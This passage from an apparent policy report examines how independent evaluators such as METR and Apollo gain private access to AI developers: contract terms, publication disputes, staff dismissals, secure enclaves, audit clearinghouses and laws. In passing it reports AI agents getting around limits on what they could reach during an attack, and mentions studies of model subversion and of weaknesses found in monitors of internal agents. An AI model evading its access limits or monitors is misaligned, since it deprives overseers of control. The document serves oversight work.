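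The published terms give evaluators much less access than employees have. An OpenAI employee who studies misalignment can presumably ask a colleague an unplanned question or search old discussions for the reason behind a decision. An evaluator who can speak only to selected people cannot do that, even with excellent data. Limiting access to what a task requires is normal security practice, but it works less well for investigations because evaluators often don't know which records they need until they have seen others.

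The difference in access is also harder to attribute to the evaluator, because METR has employee-like access at Anthropic but access to one training run at OpenAI. OpenAI may have good security reasons for being more careful, and its first phase could still lead to something closer to the pledge. But the follow-on work it has described would broaden particular assessments, and nothing it has announced would give an evaluator the general access that Altman promised.

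### Negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. This would have conflicted with both companies' public statements. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

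Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would reserve the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

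The accounts can be partly reconciled. Anthropic's tiers, announced a week later, give METR the freedom it described and require approval for SecureBio's report. The anonymous sources may have been describing an opening position, or terms for newer evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, though such clauses are common in the technology industry. An evaluator's independence under such a contract depends on how it defines confidential information. A definition that includes any non-public fact about a model could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

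The developers' main fear was that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. Under one proposal, employees would have observed embedded teams as they worked. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could prevent some leaks, but employees are less likely to admit a safety problem with a company representative in the room. On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

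A ban on working at two companies would still let METR send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organizations, each evaluator could serve only one developer at a time, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside. METR's two arrangements suggest that the companies did not insist on applying the ban to whole organizations.

### Three dismissals

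Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

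Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues less willing to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators.

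OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, relays a further statement that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluation.

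Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published what the researchers allegedly shared, and it may have legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private. The researchers have given more detail, but they might not know everything the company found.

Even if the dismissals were justified, an engineer who sees a colleague lose a job after working with METR, and can't find out which rule the colleague broke, has good reason to answer evaluators' questions as briefly as possible. The next evaluators at OpenAI may therefore hear less from its staff than the August team did, and they would have no easy way to measure the difference. Clear written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would help, as would letting employees raise concerns in confidence.

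### How the terms compare with outside proposals

Two proposals from September 2026 offer a standard for judging the arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 18, sets out five conditions. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

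The first condition is that evaluators be independent, meaning that developers do not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. METR meets this condition well and took no payment for the August inquiry. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but a developer that wants to buy its evaluator is not at arm's length from it.

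The letter also asks developers to use several evaluators with different expertise across a range of risks. OpenAI has more organizations, but they all work on alignment and related safeguards. Anthropic has named fewer, but SecureBio's review covers biological and chemical weapons, which OpenAI's first phase does not.

On transparency, the Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It would also let evaluators speak directly to a company's board. Anthropic's narrow redactions and Apollo's right to explain what is missing come fairly close to the Forum's rule on redactions. Neither company appears to have set a date when redacted material must become public, or promised evaluators direct contact with its board.

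The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. None of the announced terms clearly provides this. If a developer declined to renew an arrangement after a harsh report, the evaluator would struggle to prove retaliation, since the developer could say its priorities had changed.

Finally, the Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to this but also excludes model architecture and legally privileged material. OpenAI is much further from it. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted access to selected models for six weeks. It may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none, but its decision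 suggests that evaluators can't always insist on the minimum conditions they publish.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on September 21 by the AI policy research group GovAI, focuses on how developers should organize the work. It recommends starting immediately with three subjects: the monitoring of agents that a company uses internally, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems.

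OpenAI's agreements cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring to some extent. Apollo will examine whether subversion would be detectable, and METR has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of monitoring. None of the four agreements appears to focus on permissions and security controls, which is odd because the Hugging Face attack began when agents got around the limits on what they could reach. Apollo's two reports in four months would be more frequent than GovAI recommends, but the work would then stop unless OpenAI extended it. METR's placement at Anthropic could be continuous and cover all three subjects, although neither organization appears to have announced a reporting schedule.

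GovAI's preference for continuous work is practical because a model's behavior can change during training and a company can change its safeguards on any day. An evaluator who is present for four months of a year has a little over a 40% chance of being there for at least part of a serious problem that lasts one month, assuming the problem is equally likely to begin at any time. Records may let the evaluator discover a problem that ended before the placement began, but only if the company kept them and the agreement covers that period.

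### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell, the security specialist who objected to the size of METR's team, also argues that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to the company. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he points out that large banks have resident teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Krell's employer sells security services, but his argument does not depend on that.

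How much six people can achieve depends on what they are looking for. Suppose they can examine a share *f* of a company's records, chosen at random, and a problem appears in *k* separate records. The chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If six people examine 5% of the records, they have a 92% chance of finding a problem that appears in 50 records, but only a 5% chance of finding one that appears in a single record. They could therefore find that staff routinely ignore alerts from a monitor, but miss the one occasion when someone switched the monitor off.

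Evaluators can do better than this by looking where they expect problems. Employee-level access helps because they can follow one suspicious record to others. They can do worse if the company selects the records, as the August team might have if its work had ended with the first 285 transcripts. Six people who can search freely may be more useful than 20 who are given a prepared set of documents.

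AI agents can raise *f* considerably, as they did in the August inquiry. But an agent that reads every record and notices a real problem only half the time is no better than a perfectly reliable reader who covers half the records. The August team also found the agents' reports long and hard to check. Better analysis tools would therefore help a small team more than a modest increase in its size, provided the team can test the tools on records where it already knows the answer.

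The arrangements have grown quickly. The August inquiry used at most 18 person-days on site, while Apollo's placement of six people for four months amounts to about 520, nearly 30 times as many. By mid-November, two developers had named six organizations as embedded evaluators or partners in similar work, and METR was the only one working with both. This growth happened within three months and without a law requiring it, which is evidence that non-public access can expand beyond occasional reviews.

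It is less clear whether the growth can continue without new negotiations. Anthropic's tiers could let another evaluator join on existing terms. OpenAI's common protocols for subjects such as on-site security, disputes and conflicts of interest could also save time, but OpenAI still has to agree on a scope with each evaluator.

Rules that protect secrets could also increase the number of evaluators needed. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods. If such a rule kept evaluators away from other developers for two months after each four-month placement, a person who moved between companies could complete two placements a year instead of three. Keeping six evaluators at a developer all year would then require nine people instead of six. For seven developers, the total would rise from 42 to 63, which is more than METR's staff. Leaving the same people at one company would avoid these two-month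 gaps, but they might gradually become less willing to criticize colleagues they see every day.

The most important evidence is what these teams find and whether they can publish it, and most of that is still to come. A November 23 copy of METR's list of posts included no report identified as coming from either embedded arrangement, although the list is incomplete and omits even the August inquiry. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027.

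## What could make non-public access easier to scale?

Another developer hosting a team like Apollo's would have to negotiate the terms of access, interviews and redactions with it almost from scratch. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to reduce that work or to make developers accept it. Some versions of these proposals are already in use, mostly on a small scale.

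### Standard terms

If developers and evaluators started from common terms, they would need to negotiate only the exceptions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers access, payment and publication. GovAI recommends contract templates and a liaison at each company to coordinate the work. For example, if a developer's lawyers can handle two negotiations at a time and each takes six weeks, ten agreements take 30 weeks. A template that cut each negotiation to one week would reduce the total to five weeks.

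Developers' terms for non-public access varied widely in 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared these terms for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, relying largely on the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | Most access given to any outside evaluator | Longest testing period before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model without safety training or filters | Between 2 and 3 weeks | Free for tests of the released model, approval needed for earlier tests |
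| Google DeepMind | Model with its safety filters off | Between 3 and 5 weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | Model without safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Model without safety training or filters | Not stated | Free after the model's release |

xAI reported the longest testing period but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders had nobody to ask whether this was true. Payment varied too. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators for their time, whereas METR accepts access and tokens but no payment for risk assessments. A standard could allow both if it made evaluators disclose payments and banned fees that depend on the findings.

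Security requirements would also be easier to standardize by type of access than by evaluator. Hurel and colleagues set out a matrix of six types of access, from sending simple queries to accessing the developer's computing infrastructure. They rate how severe seven security risks are for each type, though the ratings are only indicative, and assign every safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. If developers adopted the same matrix, an evaluator that had passed one company's security check might not need a different one for the next.

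When an evaluator requests something that nobody foresaw, GovAI recommends that the developer provide it unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must then share.

That still leaves the developer to judge its own reasons. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a way to settle disputes between developers and independent verification organizations, which are licensed outside evaluators. Before testing, the evaluator would record its question, the version of the system and the evidence it needs. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms.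 Researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose other data.

Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result of an evaluation. Otherwise a company could withhold the records that would make it fail and receive a report that mentions no failures.

Standard terms would remove much of the repeated negotiation, but developers would still choose whether to accept them. Strict minimum terms might reduce the number of engagements, because a developer that would have allowed a narrow test might refuse a broad one. Evaluators may also accept less than the standard they support, as Transluce did at OpenAI. A standard with several clearly labeled tiers would at least let readers see how far an engagement fell short of the full standard.

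### Private questions for a private model

Testing a closed model usually puts one side at risk, because either the developer hands over its weights or the evaluator sends its private questions to the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that current methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators, who usually have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep their questions.

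A secure enclave could replace that promise with a technical barrier. It is a sealed area of a computer's hardware in which a program can run without the computer's owner seeing the data inside. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and AISI. It worked as follows:

1. Anthropic and AISI each put their private material on their own server, together with an invented version in the same format.
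2. A researcher wrote the test using the invented versions, then submitted the code with rules about how it could use the real material and who could see the results.
3. Both organizations read the code and signed it.
4. The enclave's hardware signed a record of the software it had loaded, and an outside service checked that record against what the organizations expected. This check is called attestation.
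5. The model and the questions traveled to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, so people spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on what to run. This delay would be minor for a fixed benchmark but large for exploratory work. If an evaluator revised its code 50 times and each revision needed the same discussion, the calls would take about 22 hours.

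The trial put no secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of AISI's own questions. The outside researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, whereas Anthropic withholds the full architecture of its own model even from the METR staff in its offices.

Google has since used the method on a commercial model, in a pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organizations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unreleased questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's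 AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

This shows that enclaves can protect real secrets on both sides. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and was already on sale, so the main gain was privacy for the questions. A leading model would need many more processors working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between them could reveal confidential information about the system. An evaluator also has to trust whoever runs the attestation service. Attestation confirms which software ran, but does not by itself show that the weights are those of the model the company sells. An evaluator could check this by comparing some answers with the public product's, but this isn't possible for an unreleased model.

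Enclaves would help most with tests that need the weights, since an ordinary API already hides the weights from evaluators who only send questions. If a test requires access to a model's activations, an enclave could in principle run the evaluator's code on them and return only the agreed measurements. More evaluators could then run such tests without more people being able to copy the weights.

The same approach can work for training data. The research group EleutherAI describes an evaluation in which an outsider used OpenMined's PySyft software to search private training data for harmful material. The outsider first learned the data's structure from mock data. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is also working with OpenMined and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

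But an enclave can run only prewritten tests. The August investigators at OpenAI kept changing their questions as they read, and they could not have interviewed staff through an enclave. GovAI adds that on-site work allows stronger physical controls than remote access. Enclaves could therefore take over many routine tests, but investigations would still need people on site.

### AI agents as testers and readers

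*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by fathomai, points out that evaluators have to keep repeating tests because models' answers vary and updates change their behavior. AI agents can repeat these tests cheaply, which would ease the shortage of experts.

AI agents' measured error rates vary with the task. Agents missed 4% of the flaws planted in small medical models, but 42% of the behaviors in AuditBench even with the best tool. Less is known about how reliably agents read a company's records, though GovAI describes the agents that analyzed the Hugging Face attack as often unreliable.

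Even a fairly accurate agent can produce mostly false alarms when problems are rare. Let *p* be the share of records that contain a problem, *s* the share of those problems that the agent catches, and *f* the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags. The share of its flags that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 records contain a problem, and the agent catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 9 real problems and about 200 harmless records, so only 4% of its flags will be real. At ten minutes per record, people could still check the flags in about 35 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours to read everything. But the evaluators would miss one problem, and the time saved would not make up for that if it was the most serious one.

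Evaluators can estimate *s* by planting records with known problems. If an agent finds 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. But real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if a model tried to hide them.

According to GovAI and METR, METR staff found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI when they attacked the automated systems that monitor the companies' internal agents. An evaluator's reading agents will probably have unknown vulnerabilities too, and evaluators have had less time to test them.

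Running a second agent helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two agents that each miss 10% of problems would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Evaluators inside a company may have little choice of model. OpenAI is unlikely to want its records sent to a competitor's API, so a team there will tend to use OpenAI's models, as the August team did. An open-weight model running on the company's own machines could serve as the second agent while keeping the records in-house, although it might be less capable.

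Automation lets each evaluator cover more material, but it doesn't help evaluators if the developer refuses them access. It could also create more work for the developer if agents flag hundreds of items that only its engineers can explain.

### Accreditation and shared funding

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US government create a central clearinghouse for AI auditing. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this to financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts.

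If a neutral party assigned evaluators, they would have less reason to soften a report for fear of losing the next invitation, since the developer could not replace them. If two of ten evaluators are lenient, a developer that chooses its own can hire a lenient one every year. With random assignment, the chance of getting a lenient one three years in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This works only where several evaluators are qualified, because if just two can assess biological risks, a developer will soon know both well.

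A clearinghouse would also reduce the number of contracts. If ten evaluators and seven developers each signed only with the clearinghouse, they would need 17 agreements instead of up to 70.

The companies involved seem able to afford the cost. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, an AAL-1 audit for each of 28 models a year would cost between $8.4 million and $16.8 million, or at most $2.4 million per developer if seven developers split it equally. The harder problem is that the fees are optional, so a company with poor practices could choose not to take part.

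Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar pool, the AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start with money from its founding members. The fund could begin without waiting for Congress. But the Forum represents the companies under evaluation, so it would need to give up control over who receives the money. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund with a protected reserve to pay for a second opinion when a company disputes a finding. They adapted the idea from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense.

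Someone also has to check the evaluators, a role sometimes called the auditor of auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe an oversight body that would decide who qualifies, run security checks on evaluators and their staff, and disqualify those who mishandle secrets. It would also judge whether an evaluator's information requests were proportionate. Developers could then rely on its security checks instead of each conducting their own.

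The oversight body could test evaluators as well as inspect their paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues mention the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use, in which an examiner analyzes a sample whose correct result the organizers already know. Models with planted behaviors, like those in AuditBench, could be used to test AI evaluators in the same way. If an evaluator missed most of the planted flaws, its reports of finding no problems in other models would be weak evidence that those models had none.

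Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If so, political pressure could also affect whom a federal clearinghouse accredits.

A demanding process could also exclude small organizations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite the related concern that evaluators and company staff already share social networks and ideas about AI risk. An oversight body drawn from the same circle might accredit people who agree with it. Kalkar and Chowdhury are affiliated with evaluation organizations, which would gain from more funding and clearer rules but might also have to meet stricter standards.

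### Laws that compel access and laws that create demand

Standards, enclaves and clearinghouses all depend on developers agreeing to take part. A law can require a developer to undergo an evaluation or open its records. Many new laws instead make evaluators more credible or their reports more valuable, to encourage companies to seek evaluations voluntarily.

| Measure | Status | Does a developer have to undergo evaluation? | What it offers evaluators |
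|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories do, with two exceptions | Specified access, information, time and resources |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Steady demand for audits |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | An official designation |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state register, which AI auditors must join by 2029 |
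| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | A pilot with up to five approved organizations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | It would, every six months, for very large frontier developers | A federal license |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No legal duty | A public commitment to independent evaluation |

The EU code has the most specific rules on access. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, token probabilities, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide relevant training data, past test results and enough time, and may not store or analyze the evaluators' questions without permission. Full compliance would give evaluators much more access than any developer in the 2025 comparison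 reported providing.

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that its model is about as safe as one that has been through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is sensible because a law cannot quickly increase the number of experts, but it lets companies use the shortage as a reason not to evaluate. A company could offer two days of access with a veto over the report, receive no acceptable applications and claim that it had made reasonable efforts. Whether the authorities accepted this would depend on what they counted as reasonable. A public register of accredited evaluators would make the claim easier to check, because officials could ask which of them had received an offer and on what terms.

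The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act, which also applies to companies that have not signed the code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding access to a model, appointing independent experts to evaluate it, and fining a developer that refuses. An outside evaluator gets access through these powers only if the Commission appoints it.

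According to GovAI, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to check their compliance with the relevant section of the law. It does not give any particular evaluator a right to access. The section also requires developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so an auditor might find that a company had followed a weak framework. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but because developers hire them, their independence in practice will depend heavily on how Illinois applies that rule.

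California's laws mainly address the supply of evaluators. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate organizations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but Kalkar and colleagues note that no developer has to use them. Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer by letting those that pass an evaluation use the result as supporting evidence in some civil cases. This may attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but those with the most to hide would still have good reason not to volunteer.

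The White House Accord also creates demand for independent evaluation without imposing a duty, since its signatories can decide what that evaluation involves. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring assessments twice a year by organizations that the Department of Commerce licenses. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, which would remove one reason to avoid the work. It would also override some state laws on AI governance.

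A mandate at company level would need the equivalent of 21 full-time workers if seven developers each had two assessments a year and each assessment occupied six people for three months (7 × 2 × 6 × ¼). METR alone has more staff than that, although not all of them do this kind of work. A duty to assess every important model for every category of risk would need far more people.

Legal authority to demand records is also not enough when the organization being audited doesn't have them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for the data and failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which hampered later audits. An auditor examining a bank's chatbot could have the same trouble if the bank has no information about the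 underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want laws that make developers share such information with evaluators of other companies' products that use their models.

### Publishing more

A developer can also reduce the need for private access by publishing more. Any number of evaluators can read published material without a contract, a security check or more of the developer's time.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, publicly explains why Anthropic considers its models' risks low. METR needed only the internal version of the report to review the section on misalignment. Outside researchers can review the public version in much the same way, to the extent that it matches the internal one, and can publish their criticism without Anthropic's approval.

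If Anthropic had published the staff survey's questions, any reader could have noticed one of the February report's weaknesses, which was that the survey's answer options were too coarse. The questions would probably not help a competitor train a better model.

Developers could start by sharing material that is useful to evaluators but of little use to competitors or attackers. This might include the wording of surveys, the number of test runs, the reasons for discarding results, and the model versions each evaluator received. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation produce a public statement of its scope, result and limitations. They would also share anonymous findings from many evaluations with policymakers and standards bodies. However, there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which one an anonymous finding described.

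Some of the most informative evidence cannot be published safely. For example, a detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses would help people or models evade the monitor. Secure access, or having several evaluators read the same private records, would suit such evidence better than publication.

Companies also choose what to publish. Publishing the February survey would have shown that its answer options were vague, but someone would still have had to compare Anthropic's summary with the original replies to find the one that Anthropic miscounted.
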